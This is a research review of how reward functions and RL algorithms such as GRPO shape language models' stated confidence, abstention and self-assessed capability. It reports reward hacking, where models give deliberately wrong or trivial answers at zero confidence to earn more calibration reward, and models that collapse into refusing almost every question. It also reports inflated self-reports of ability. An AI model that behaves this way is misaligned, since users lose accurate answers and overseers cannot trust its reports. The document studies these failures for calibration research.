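An overseer may want to know which step of a solution is doubtful. Wu and colleagues trained models to state a confidence for each step, but they could grade only the final answer. They combined the confidences into one number, by multiplying them or taking the lowest, and scored that number against whether the final answer was correct.

Such a reward encourages an accurate combined number but does not determine the separate ones. If a ten-step solution has an 11% chance of being right, stating 80% for every step gives the correct product, even if nine steps are certain and one is very doubtful. Using the lowest confidence instead of the product encourages the model to give the doubtful step 11%, but the other nine numbers don't affect the reward as long as they are higher.

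GPT-5 judged whether each step was correct. The calibration error for individual steps on BeyondAIME was 0.46 before training, 0.31 after training with the product and 0.26 after training with the minimum. Both methods reduced this error, although neither reward required the model to report its belief about every step.

PPO, the algorithm used to train most of the models, provides another estimate of confidence because it trains a second network, the *critic*, to predict the final reward as the model writes. The critic minimises squared error, so if the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, its best output is the probability of eventual success. At the end of a response, the critic's estimate had a calibration error of 0.06 on BeyondAIME, lower than that of any stated confidence tested.

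In the middle of a solution, the critic's output stayed high at the step where the mistake occurred and fell later, when the model identified a contradiction. Wu and colleagues regard this as a failure to measure confidence in individual steps, which it is. But the penalty selects for this behaviour, since the critic has to predict the final result from the text so far. On SimpleQA, the critic's calibration error was 0.67, compared with 0.46 for stated confidence.

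### When a wrong answer earns more

Rewarding calibration can also reduce accuracy. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer minus k times the Brier score. A model whose answer has a chance p of being right, and which states p, earns on average

p − kp(1 − p).

It could instead write something certainly wrong and state a confidence of 0, which earns 0. Giving up in this way pays whenever

p < 1 − 1/k.

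For k = 1, giving up never earns a higher expected reward than an honest attempt. For k = 2, it does on every question the model has less than a 50% chance of getting right, and for k = 10 that threshold is 90%. Without the correctness term, an honest attempt never earns a higher expected reward than giving up.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* gives conditions that rule this out for a much wider class of rewards. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. The expected reward is pf(q) + (1 − p)g(q). For honesty to be best at every p, the slopes must have the form

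f′(q) = (1 − q)w(q) and g′(q) = −qw(q),

where w(q) is the weight on the threshold q and is never negative.

A safe reward must also make a better answer worth at least as much as a worse one. Let V(p) be the expected reward for honestly stating p. When p rises slightly, the effects of the changing confidence cancel, which leaves

V′(p) = f(p) − g(p).

The reward for a right answer, f, minus the reward for a wrong one, g, must never be negative. As confidence increases, f never falls and g never rises, so this gap is smallest when confidence is near 0. The only further condition is therefore f(0) ≥ g(0), so a right answer given with almost no confidence must earn at least as much as a wrong one. The correctness reward minus the Brier score just meets this condition, because both answers earn 0. Subtracting twice the Brier score fails, because the right answer earns −1 and the wrong one earns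 0. The logarithmic score also fails, because its penalty for a right answer grows without limit as confidence approaches 0.

If V decreases anywhere, a model can earn more reward by giving worse answers, even if it has no option to decline. Suppose V is higher at 0.2 than at 0.4, and the model's best answer has a 40% chance of being right. If the model gives that answer half the time and nonsense the other half, always with 20% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated and earns more reward than if it always gave its best answer with 40% confidence, although it is right only half as often.

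### How often models give up

The same paper tested these predictions on Qwen 2.5 3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, with four datasets. One was a version of HotpotQA with none, one or both of the useful sources removed. Two others, BigMath and DeepMath, contain mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training. The DeepMath column covers the easiest third of its problems.

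| Reward | HotpotQA, both sources | One source | No useful source | DeepMath, easiest third | BigMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 53.1 | 67.4 |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 51.1 | 66.8 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 67.1 |
| Correctness with logarithmic score | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 63.4 |
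| Negative Brier score alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The results on the modified HotpotQA follow the theory well. The safe reward left accuracy almost unchanged. Doubling the Brier term reduced accuracy by 16% in relative terms when both sources were present and by 54% when neither was. The logarithmic score, under which giving up has a higher expected reward than trying when the chance of success is below 65%, reduced accuracy more at every level of difficulty. The model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

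The BigMath result is harder to explain. On the hardest third of the problems, the correctness-only model got 32.3% right. Giving up on many of these problems would have earned more under the doubled Brier term, but the model trained with that term still got 31.9% right. The paper leaves open when models find the exploit. One possibility is that training can reinforce only responses the model already sometimes produces, so a model that rarely gives up on mathematics problems is seldom rewarded for doing so.

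The other experiments with the logarithmic score also gave mixed results. *Beyond Binary Rewards* describes a task in which a model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. With the logarithmic score, the model gave the invalid answer nearly every time, and its accuracy and calibration error were both 0. With the Brier score, it was right 34% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.02.

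However, when they used the same logarithmic reward on HotpotQA with a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 59.5%, close to the 62.1% for the Brier version. The 3-billion-parameter model had lost most of its accuracy on similar questions. They suspect that both the data and model size matter, but comparing two models that also differ in training setup is not enough to separate these causes.

Training with the Brier score as the only reward caused a collapse in both laboratories. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a model that already answered 63% of HotpotQA questions correctly fell to zero accuracy as it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0.

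Training can avoid this collapse without a correctness term. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025), by Stangel, Bani-Harouni and colleagues, trains confidence using a logarithmic score with a capped penalty. It showed that accuracy is preserved if the calibration reward affects only the part of the response that discusses and states the confidence. The reward then gives the model no reason to change its answer, and the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence matches the answer's probability of being correct. When the HotpotQA researchers tried this with the Brier score, starting from the correctness-only model, accuracy was 62.0% and calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.08. Training answers and confidence together gave a lower calibration error of 0.03.

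The logarithmic score is also safe if its weight is small enough and the model cannot state a confidence too close to 0. In experiments with the 3-billion-parameter model, the lowest possible confidence was 1/202. With a weight of 0.19, a right answer at that confidence earns 0, and a wrong one earns slightly less. The model trained with this reward was about as accurate as the correctness-only model on all four datasets.

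For designers who want a model to decline hard questions, *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* suggests taking a safe reward and subtracting f(t) from the reward for right answers and g(t) from the reward for wrong ones, so that declining is better when the model's chance of being right, p, is below t. The threshold is no longer t if the model can also give up completely by giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0. With the correctness reward minus the Brier score, after the subtraction, an honest answer earns (p − t)² on average and giving up earns t², so giving up earns more whenever p is below 2t. A designer who wants a threshold of 0.5 should therefore set t to 0.25.

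### Which way the errors lean

A safe reward has the right optimum, but it can still push an imperfect model to one side of it. When a model states q and its true chance is p, raising q slightly changes the expected reward at the rate (p − q)w(q). The weight w(p) is therefore also the curvature of the expected reward at its peak. Adding up these changes gives the expected loss from overstating or understating the chance by d:

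- overstating by d costs the integral of u·w(p + u) for u from 0 to d
- understating by d costs the integral of u·w(p − u) over the same range.

If the weight w rises with confidence, the score penalises overstating confidence more than understating it by the same amount, because overstating crosses thresholds with larger weights. The reverse is true if w falls. The Brier score has a constant w, so it penalises both equally.

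This affects the average report when a model can't control its confidence exactly. Suppose its answer has a 60% chance of being right, but random variation always puts its stated confidence 20 points above or below the value it aims for. Under the Brier score, it should still aim for 60%. Under the reward that gives q for a right answer and q + log(1 − q) for a wrong one, w(q) is 1/(1 − q), which rises steeply, so the best value to aim for is about 52%.

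The lean arises when a model can't state the best number. Failing to tell answers apart does not cause it by itself. If a model can't distinguish answers with a 40% chance of being correct from equally common answers with an 80% chance, it should state 60% for both under any strictly proper score.

The same thing can happen with reported uncertainty about a quantity. The penalty (y − r)²/s + log s elicits the mean as r and the variance as s. If a repair time has a standard deviation of 4 hours and the model reports the right mean, reporting a standard deviation of 2 hours raises the expected penalty by 1.61, while reporting 6 hours raises it by only 0.26. A model that often misses the true spread should therefore lean towards overstating uncertainty, even though reporting the true spread minimises the expected penalty.

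*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* tests whether trained models are overconfident or underconfident as predicted, using eight rewards ordered from the one predicted to cause the most overconfidence to the one predicted to cause the most underconfidence. In the "Overconfidence-k" family, w(q) is proportional to 1/(1/k + q), which falls as confidence rises. In the "Underconfidence-k" family, it is proportional to 1/(1/k + 1 − q), which rises with confidence. A larger k makes the weights more unequal. The correctness-only reward is at the overconfident extreme, and the reward with w(q) = 1/(1 − q), which the paper calls the Brier-log hybrid, is at the underconfident extreme.

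The table shows the expected reward lost by stating 80% or 40% confidence in an answer that has a 60% chance of being right. The last column shows Qwen 2.5 3B's average confidence minus its accuracy on BigMath, in percentage points, after training with each reward.

| Reward | Loss from stating 80% | Loss from stating 40% | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 | 31.7 |
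| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 18.3 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.020 | 0.028 | 3.8 |
| Overconfidence-1 | 0.030 | 0.035 | 1.5 |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 0.040 | 0.040 | 2.4 |
| Underconfidence-1 | 0.052 | 0.043 | 1.9 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.065 | 0.043 | −4.2 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.077 | 0.038 | 0.5 |

The overall trend matches the prediction, but the exact order does not. The hybrid should have produced the most underconfident model, yet its average confidence was slightly too high. The differences among the last six rewards are also small, at most eight points.

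Weak penalties for miscalibration could also explain the trend. Before training, the model stated an average confidence of 95% but got 25% of the problems right. The rewards at the top of the table have lopsided weights, but they also penalise miscalibration very little. The Brier version penalises stating 80% instead of 60% eight times as much as Overconfidence-1000 does. A model trained with the weaker reward might therefore remain overconfident because it had little incentive to change. Repeating the experiment with a model that starts out underconfident would separate the two explanations. Overconfidence-1000 should make that model overconfident if the lopsided weights matter most, but leave it underconfident if the weak penalty matters most.

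Errors in opposite directions also partly cancel in the averages. The model trained with the ordinary Brier term got 95% of the easiest third of BigMath right but stated an average confidence of 86%. It was also underconfident on the middle third, by 3 points. Since it was overconfident by 2.4 points over the whole test, it must have been considerably overconfident on the hardest third.

The researchers also trained Qwen 3 4B on two datasets and Gemma 4 E2B, a small model from Google, on one. With the four runs of Qwen 2.5 3B, this made seven combinations of model and dataset, and all except Qwen 3 4B on DeepMath showed the same general trend. The paper attributes this exception to the many responses that broke the required format, which lowered the model's measured accuracy and distorted the comparison with its confidence.

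## Can the training algorithm change the statistic while the reward stays the same?

Rewards affect a language model only through the training algorithm, which converts them into adjustments to the network. Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant doesn't change which report is best. But one of the most common algorithms rescales rewards by a factor that differs between groups of answers, which can make a strictly proper score reward reports of certainty.

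### From rewards to updates

Language models usually learn from rewards through *policy-gradient* methods. These sample several answers to a question, score each one and compare the score with a baseline. Answers that beat the baseline become more likely, and the rest become less likely. The difference between the score and the baseline is the answer's *advantage*, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers that answer's probability.

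PPO takes its baseline from the critic network. RLOO uses the average reward of the other answers to the same question. GRPO subtracts the average reward of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation, a step called *group normalisation*.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025) show in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that subtracting the group average is harmless, because in expectation it multiplies every advantage by the same factor, (G − 1)/G, where G is the number of answers in the group. Dividing by the group's standard deviation can do more harm, because the standard deviation depends on which rewards the group happened to receive.

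For right-or-wrong rewards, the division mainly changes which questions get the most weight. Dr. GRPO, a version of the algorithm without the division, maximises the average success rate p. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), ordinary GRPO with large groups instead maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p, which has slope 1/√(p(1 − p)). A small improvement on a question the model gets right 1% of the time therefore counts five times as much as the same improvement on one it gets right half the time.

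*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) treats this as one case of a general rule: how an algorithm computes advantages determines which increasing function of the success rate it maximises. The choice of function can change which statistic the model learns to report. Suppose the right answer is A for 60% of some questions and B for the other 40%, and the model can't tell which are which. If the algorithm maximises the success rate itself, the best policy is to always answer A, the mode. The arcsine function gives the same result. If the function were the logarithm, the best policy would be to answer A 60% of the time and B 40%.

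### Proper scores that produce certainty

Bereket and Leskovec tested what happens when the outcome is random. In a simulation, they gave each of 20 categories of question its own probability of "yes" and drew the answers at random. The model was a table that set, for each category, how often to state each probability from 0.01 to 0.99, and the reward was the logarithmic score. In a second experiment, they used results from real experiments to train the language model Qwen3-4B to predict whether suppressing a given gene in a cell would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity.

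| Algorithm | Calibration error, simulation | Calibration error, gene experiment | Accuracy, simulation | Accuracy, gene experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 75% | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 75% | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 75% | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 75% | 67% |

In the simulation, GRPO drove the report to 0.99 for every category with a true probability above 0.5 and to 0.01 for every category below it. When probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, those above 0.5 average 0.75, so a report of 0.99 is too high by 0.24 on average. Accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 a report falls, so this exaggeration did not lower it. The problem was visible in the reward, however. In the gene experiment, GRPO's average reward on validation questions began to fall early in training.

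The cause is that all the answers in a group are scored against the same outcome. Suppose one answer reports 0.88 and another 0.92. If the event happens, the higher report's logarithmic reward is larger by 0.04. If it doesn't, the lower report's is larger by 0.41. This ratio of about nine to one makes 0.9 the best report for someone whose belief is 0.9. GRPO divides the small difference by a small standard deviation and the large difference by a large one, which makes them equal. The higher report then has the larger normalised reward on average whenever the event is more likely than not.

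The same calculation works for any strictly proper score when the reports in a group are close together. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which a report exceeds the group's average report. After the division, its advantage is close to z if the event happens and −z if it doesn't, whatever the slopes of the original score. For a belief p, the expected advantage is

pz − (1 − p)z = (2p − 1)z.

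Absolute error pushes reports in the same direction, so the algorithm has in effect replaced the mean of the outcome with its median.

The distortion develops during training. Bereket and Leskovec calculated the advantages for an event with probability 0.7 and found almost no distortion while the reports were spread evenly over all values. The distortion appeared once the reports gathered around 0.7 and grew as the reports moved higher. The pattern was similar with the Brier score.

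A model's confidence in its own answers can be distorted in the same way. Suppose a model can't distinguish between ten questions, answers each one the same way every time, and gets seven right. The answers in each group are then either all right or all wrong, so the division removes the difference between the two slopes, as it does for a random event. The model would learn to state near-certainty for all ten.

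### Where the target moves

*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends this analysis to questions with any number of outcomes. The current update pushes the model towards a new set of probabilities. These are calculated by dividing each outcome's probability by the standard deviation of the rewards that the model's current range of reports would earn if that outcome occurred, then rescaling the results to add up to 1.

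Suppose the belief is 0.7 for "yes" and 0.3 for "no", and the rewards have a spread of 0.1 if the answer is yes and 0.2 if it is no. Dividing each probability by the corresponding spread gives 0.7/0.1 = 7 and 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, so the target for "yes" is 7/8.5, or about 0.82. This doubles the odds of "yes", as would weighting the "yes" outcome twice as heavily in a proper score.

A fixed weight is easy to correct for afterwards, but the weights GRPO introduces change as the reports change. If reports cluster tightly around 0.7 under a proper score, the target is 0.84. Once they reach 0.84, the target rises to 0.93. If reports end up at 0.99 for every belief above 0.5, they no longer contain the information needed to correct them.

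The target can also be less confident than the belief. If the belief is 0.7 but the reports cluster around 0.2, the same formula gives a target of 0.37. Ye and colleagues prove that the target is at least as concentrated as the belief if more probable outcomes have smaller reward spreads. Without that condition, the division can flatten the probabilities or move probability from one outcome to another.

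They tested the effect of the division on GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model that searched dated news articles and forecast events from the prediction market Polymarket. Their Brier score sums the squared errors over all options, so it runs from 0 to 2. The table shows the results after 39 training steps, based on 3,188 forecasts from each version. A higher logarithmic score is better.

| Training reward | Division | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Unusable forecasts |
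|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Logarithmic | Yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Logarithmic | No | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

Unusable forecasts received the worst possible score, and they account for about half of the difference in Brier score between the first two rows. They account for almost none of the difference between the last two, so the logarithmic pair is the cleaner comparison. In the paper's main results, the untrained model had a Brier score of 0.731, and giving every option the same probability scored 0.771. Training with the division therefore seems to have made the forecasts worse than the untrained model's.

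The accuracy of the model's top choice did not differ significantly in either pair. Most of the decline was in calibration, and the reports were too extreme, as in the simpler experiments. The confidence intervals cover variation between questions but not between training runs. The formula assumes large groups whose members have the same evidence, but this model's answers could come from different searches.

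### An error penalty that cancels out

Group normalisation can also interfere with a model's choice between answering and declining. When Wu and colleagues put an abstention threshold t in each prompt, their model failed to use it. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) attributes this failure largely to the division in group normalisation.

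Suppose the answers in a group earn only two different rewards, a higher one H and a lower one K, and a share ρ of the answers earn H. The group's mean is ρH + (1 − ρ)K, and its standard deviation is (H − K)√(ρ(1 − ρ)). Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the advantages

- √((1 − ρ)/ρ) for the higher reward
- −√(ρ/(1 − ρ)) for the lower reward.

H and K both cancel. The table shows the effect on a group of eight responses in which the model declines six times and gives two wrong answers.

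| Threshold in the prompt | Penalty for a wrong answer | Advantage of a wrong answer without the division | Advantage with the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.75 | −1.73 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.25 | −1.73 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.75 | −1.73 |

The size of the penalty affects the advantages only in groups that contain a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal. He et al. found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

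*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives the threshold a model learns instead of the intended one. When answers are rare, a group of G responses typically contains at most one answer, and the rest are refusals. That answer's advantage is √(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong. Training therefore favours answering whenever the chance of being right is above 0.5, as if the penalty were 1. With a written penalty of 4.5, the intended threshold is 0.82, so training pushes the model to answer when its chance of being right is between 0.5 and 0.82, even though refusing has a higher expected reward.

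When the model answers more often, the push again changes direction at the intended threshold. If the model's chance of answering a question correctly is between 0.5 and 0.82, the two effects balance at roughly one answer per group, so the group size determines how often the model answers that question.

Predicting a model's behaviour therefore requires knowing the penalty that the optimiser applies after all its rescaling. A designer can write a penalty of 9 into the reward and still train a model that behaves as if the penalty were 1.

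### Restoring the penalty

When He and colleagues removed the division, training became unstable because prompts with high thresholds carry very large penalties, which dominated the updates. Multiplying the rewards for each threshold by 1 − t keeps the penalties small without changing the best policy. But when they did this throughout training, the model again behaved almost identically at every threshold. They settled on multiplying by (1 − t)ᵇ and raising b from 0 to 1 during training, which gives strong penalties early on and stable updates later.

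With this method, Qwen3-4B-Base learned to decline more questions as the threshold t rose, from about 19% at t = 0.1 to about 49% at t = 0.9, averaged over eight tests. Over the same range, its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. When it had to answer every question, its accuracy was 57.4%, close to the 58.2% of a model trained only for correctness.

The model failed on factual recall, which the averages do not show. On SimpleQA-Verified, a version of the SimpleQA test, its accuracy fell short of the requested level by an average of 38 percentage points, compared with 39 for the correctness-only model. It had learned to decline more often when prompted for more certainty, but it was poor at identifying which questions it could answer correctly.

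Further tests support the explanation. When He and colleagues put the division back, the model's refusal rates at different thresholds nearly coincided again. Doubling the group size from 8 to 16 in the original method didn't help. They ran each setting only once. They cite researchers who credit the division with faster and more stable learning, but in their own test of models trained only for correctness, it barely changed accuracy.

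*TIAR* (2026) describes a related side effect. Raising the reward for declining hard questions changes the group's mean and standard deviation, and therefore the advantages of right and wrong answers. In a test, this lowered accuracy by 0.76% compared with fixed rewards, while a measure of how well the model chose when to decline improved by 0.15%. Dividing by the standard deviation may not explain all of this small drop in accuracy, because a higher reward for declining makes answering less rewarding by comparison under any algorithm.

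### Models that stop answering

Che and colleagues show how a fixed penalty for wrong answers can also lead a model to refuse nearly everything, even without group normalisation.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half the questions and a 20% chance on the other half. With a penalty of 4.5 for a wrong answer, the expected reward for answering is 0.9 − 0.1 × 4.5 = 0.45 on an easy question and 0.2 − 0.8 × 4.5 = −3.4 on a hard one. The best policy is to answer the easy questions and decline the hard ones. But a network uses many of the same parameters for both. If it doesn't yet separate them well, the large negative rewards on hard questions also make it less likely to answer easy ones.

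Let a be the probability that the model answers. Networks usually compute this probability with a logistic function, and then the gradient of the expected reward contains the factor a(1 − a). This factor is 0.25 at a = 0.5 but only about 0.001 at a = 0.001. A model that almost never answers also gets almost no feedback on the reward for answering, so it has little chance to recover.

To prevent such drift, designers often add a KL penalty, which penalises moving away from the original model. Che and colleagues prove that its pull on the answering probability contains the same factor a(1 − a), so it fades at the same point. The penalty for refusing everything is also limited. If the original model answers 88% of questions and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.01, it is only about 0.02 in units of reward. Reversing the direction of the KL penalty, so that it measures the original model's divergence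 from the new one, would keep the answering probability above a floor.

The collapse is easy to mistake for progress, because the average reward rises from a negative value towards zero as the model stops answering. It can happen only if answering every question loses reward on average, questions share parameters, and declining is one of the actions the model learns to choose. In the theory, a model doesn't collapse if it has a separate adjustable answering probability for each question.

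Che and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with RLOO, which does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, and tracked 500 questions that the model usually got right. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 in all three runs. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000. This is good evidence that the losses on hard questions made the model stop answering the easy ones.

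One run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps. It stayed near zero for about 6,000 steps before the median returned to 1, so the collapse need not be permanent. The experiments used question sets on which answering everything would lose reward. The model declined by choosing a special first word, and free-form refusals may behave differently.

He and colleagues also trained a model to decline as an action, and their model did not collapse. Their prompts included low thresholds, at which answering most questions earns more reward on average than declining, and this may have kept the probability of answering from falling too far.

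Che and colleagues propose fixing this by removing the option to decline from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and the operator withholds answers whose confidence is below the threshold. The reward combines correctness with a Brier score, as in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, but gives correctness a weight above 1. With a weight of exactly 1, a model that is always wrong and reports a confidence of 0 gains nothing at first from becoming slightly more accurate. With a larger weight, even a slight improvement raises its reward.

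Across three runs of this method with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of questions answered rose from 47% to about 80%, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier score fell from 0.27 to 0.22. The 7-billion-parameter model ended with 98% of questions answered, 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05. A simple linear function of the network's internal state produced the confidence reports in these experiments. Che and colleagues did not test whether the method works as well when the model states its confidence in words.

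## What do models' reports of their own abilities and risks measure?

A developer asks a model how many of 100 programming tasks it can solve. The model assigns equal probability to every value between 30 and 70. If training penalised each overclaimed task four times as heavily as each underclaimed task, the best report is the 0.2-quantile of this distribution, which is 38. With the penalties reversed, the best report is the 0.8-quantile, 62. The distribution is the same in both cases, with a mean of 50, but a developer who saw both reports would probably conclude that they came from models of very different ability.

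As with repair times, the gap shrinks when the model is less uncertain. If its belief were spread evenly between 45 and 55, it would report 47 or 53.

Researchers usually ask for the probability of success on each task instead of a total, and an unequal penalty can distort these answers too. Suppose the penalty is a proper score, weighted so that successes count four times as much as failures. A model that estimates a 50% chance of success on every task should then report 80% each time, and its reports will imply 80 successes per 100 tasks.

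### How predictions compare with results

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate. The overestimate shrank steadily as general capability rose among the Claude models, but not among the Llama or GPT models. Most models did better than chance at giving higher probabilities to the tasks they could solve.

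*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) reports a similar test on tasks that an agent completes by typing commands into a computer's terminal, such as configuring a system. The test compared each model's estimate of its chance of success, made from the task description alone, with its results over 32 attempts. The tasks came from two benchmarks, TBLite and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1.

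| Model | TBLite, predicted | TBLite, achieved | Terminal-Bench 2.1, predicted | Terminal-Bench 2.1, achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% | 77% | 62% |
| Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% | 56% | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% | 63% | 22% |

The gaps between predicted and actual success rates range from 13 to 41 percentage points. On TBLite, the gaps differ mainly because the models' abilities differ. The three models' average predictions are within 9 points of each other, while their success rates are up to 31 points apart. On one Terminal-Bench task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

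Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, collected estimates before, during and after work on 100 difficult software tasks. The estimates came from a separate agent built on the same model, not from the agent that did the work. The table gives average estimates at each stage, and the last column shows the effect of telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs first.

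| Model | Actual success | Before work | A quarter of the way | Halfway | Three quarters | Review of finished work | Review after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

Estimates fell during the work, but by about as much for attempts that succeeded as for attempts that failed. Looking for bugs lowered the estimates of finished work, but with GPT-5.2-Codex it lowered them equally for good and bad work, so it did not help tell the two apart.

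By contrast, when Barkan and colleagues had working agents estimate their own chances of success after every step, all ten models were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked. Agents may judge their own progress more generously than an observer would, but the two studies also used different tasks and mostly different models.

Agents in simulated homes also misjudge how well they are doing. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 100 tasks, such as finding and eating a piece of bread, and sometimes interfered, for example by making the agent drop what it was holding. The models first expected almost complete success, then lowered their forecasts towards the actual result as they worked. But their estimates of progress so far became less accurate, and in the last third of a task they exceeded actual progress by 11 to 22 points.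 GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5 assessed their progress more accurately than the nominally stronger GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, respectively.

Feedback helps some models. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine programming contracts in a row. Each contract paid $1 for a working program and cost $1 for a faulty one. They chose the tasks so that a model could solve half of them on average, and showed it the results of the contracts it accepted. Even at the ninth contract, every model predicted a success rate above 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half the contracts, which raised its profits. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned roughly nothing.

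Training can improve self-assessment much more. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to decide, before attempting a question, whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger system. The reward was +1 if the decision matched the original model's record over five attempts at the question, and −1 otherwise. This penalises both errors equally, so the best policy is to attempt a question whenever the model is more likely than not to be able to solve it.

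The researchers scored the decisions with macro F1, which weights the two choices equally, so a model that attempts everything scores badly. For Qwen3-4B on mathematics, reinforcement learning raised this score from 0.51 to 0.80 without reducing the model's problem-solving ability. Fine-tuning the same model to output only the correct decision left it with 13% of its original mathematics performance. The labels described what the model could do before training, so fine-tuning taught it to report its original ability while reducing that ability.

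A model can also get its overall success rate right without correctly predicting which questions it can solve. One version of Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on explanations from a stronger model, chose to attempt 82.4% of the questions and could solve 81.8%. Yet 21% of its decisions to attempt or skip a question were wrong, compared with 18% if it had attempted every question.

### What explains the overconfidence?

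A model may overstate its chances of success because it has poor information about its own abilities and so holds a wrong belief. Or training may never have scored its stated probabilities, so nothing pushed them towards its belief. Human raters may have preferred answers that sounded confident. The optimiser may also have exaggerated reports that would have matched the model's belief under a proper score.

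Some errors clearly come from misreading the situation. In one case from *EmbodiedMonitor*, a model dropped a piece of bread, noticed its hand was empty and concluded that it had eaten the bread, which was still visible on the floor. Models also tended to become more confident of finishing a task after wrongly reporting progress, so these mistakes affected their forecasts.

Models may also know more about AI systems in general than about themselves. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict how often they would behave in certain ways, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user disputes it. Across nine tests, the average correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, and 0.28 when they were asked instead about "capable AI agents in general". If models rely on a general idea of what AI systems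 can do, this would explain why GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B made such similar predictions. But only one of the nine tests measured ability, and models differed little in which subjects they found hard, so the study is weaker evidence about ability than about other behaviour.

A model's stated confidence can leave out information that the model has, so poor information is probably not the whole explanation. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) tested 12 models on 38 tasks and found that the models' ratings of effort and ability predicted correct answers better than their stated confidence did.

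The improvement from reinforcement learning also fits the idea that ordinary training does not score self-assessments. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues trained models on mathematics or science, and the models' decisions on programming problems then followed their own success rates more closely than another model's success rates. However, this training also gave the models new information about which questions they could solve, so the improvement does not show that their earlier beliefs were accurate.

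Barkan and colleagues used the contracts to check whether models act on their stated probabilities. For each model, they looked for a stated probability above which it accepted contracts, allowing this cut-off to vary with the money earned so far. The cut-offs accounted for almost all of the decisions and were high enough to imply that every model was risk-averse. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the decisions were roughly rational given the stated estimates, and that models chose badly because those estimates were too high.

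This is some evidence that the inflated numbers reflect real beliefs, but another explanation also fits. Suppose a model has accurate beliefs and doesn't mind risk, but states four times the true odds. It accepts any contract it has at least a 50% chance of completing, and it reports a 50% chance as 80%. It turns down contracts it reports at 70%, because their true chance is only 37%. Anyone who takes the stated numbers literally will conclude that the model is both overconfident and averse to risk, which is the combination Barkan and colleagues found in every model.

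The finding is harder to interpret because models wrote the probability immediately before the decision, so the decision may have followed from the number they had just written. Collecting the decisions in separate conversations would be a better test.

In the Python experiment, the prompt warned that claiming to be able to solve a task and then failing would be a very serious mistake. The models overclaimed anyway, so they were not adjusting their reports to how serious the prompt said this error was.

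Group normalisation is also unlikely to be the main cause, at least if it acted on tasks like those in Kaddour and colleagues' study. It drives reports towards 0 when success is less likely than failure. The models succeeded 22% to 35% of the time and were poor at telling good work from bad, so most reports should have been near 0. Instead, the reports they gave when reviewing finished work averaged 61% to 77%.

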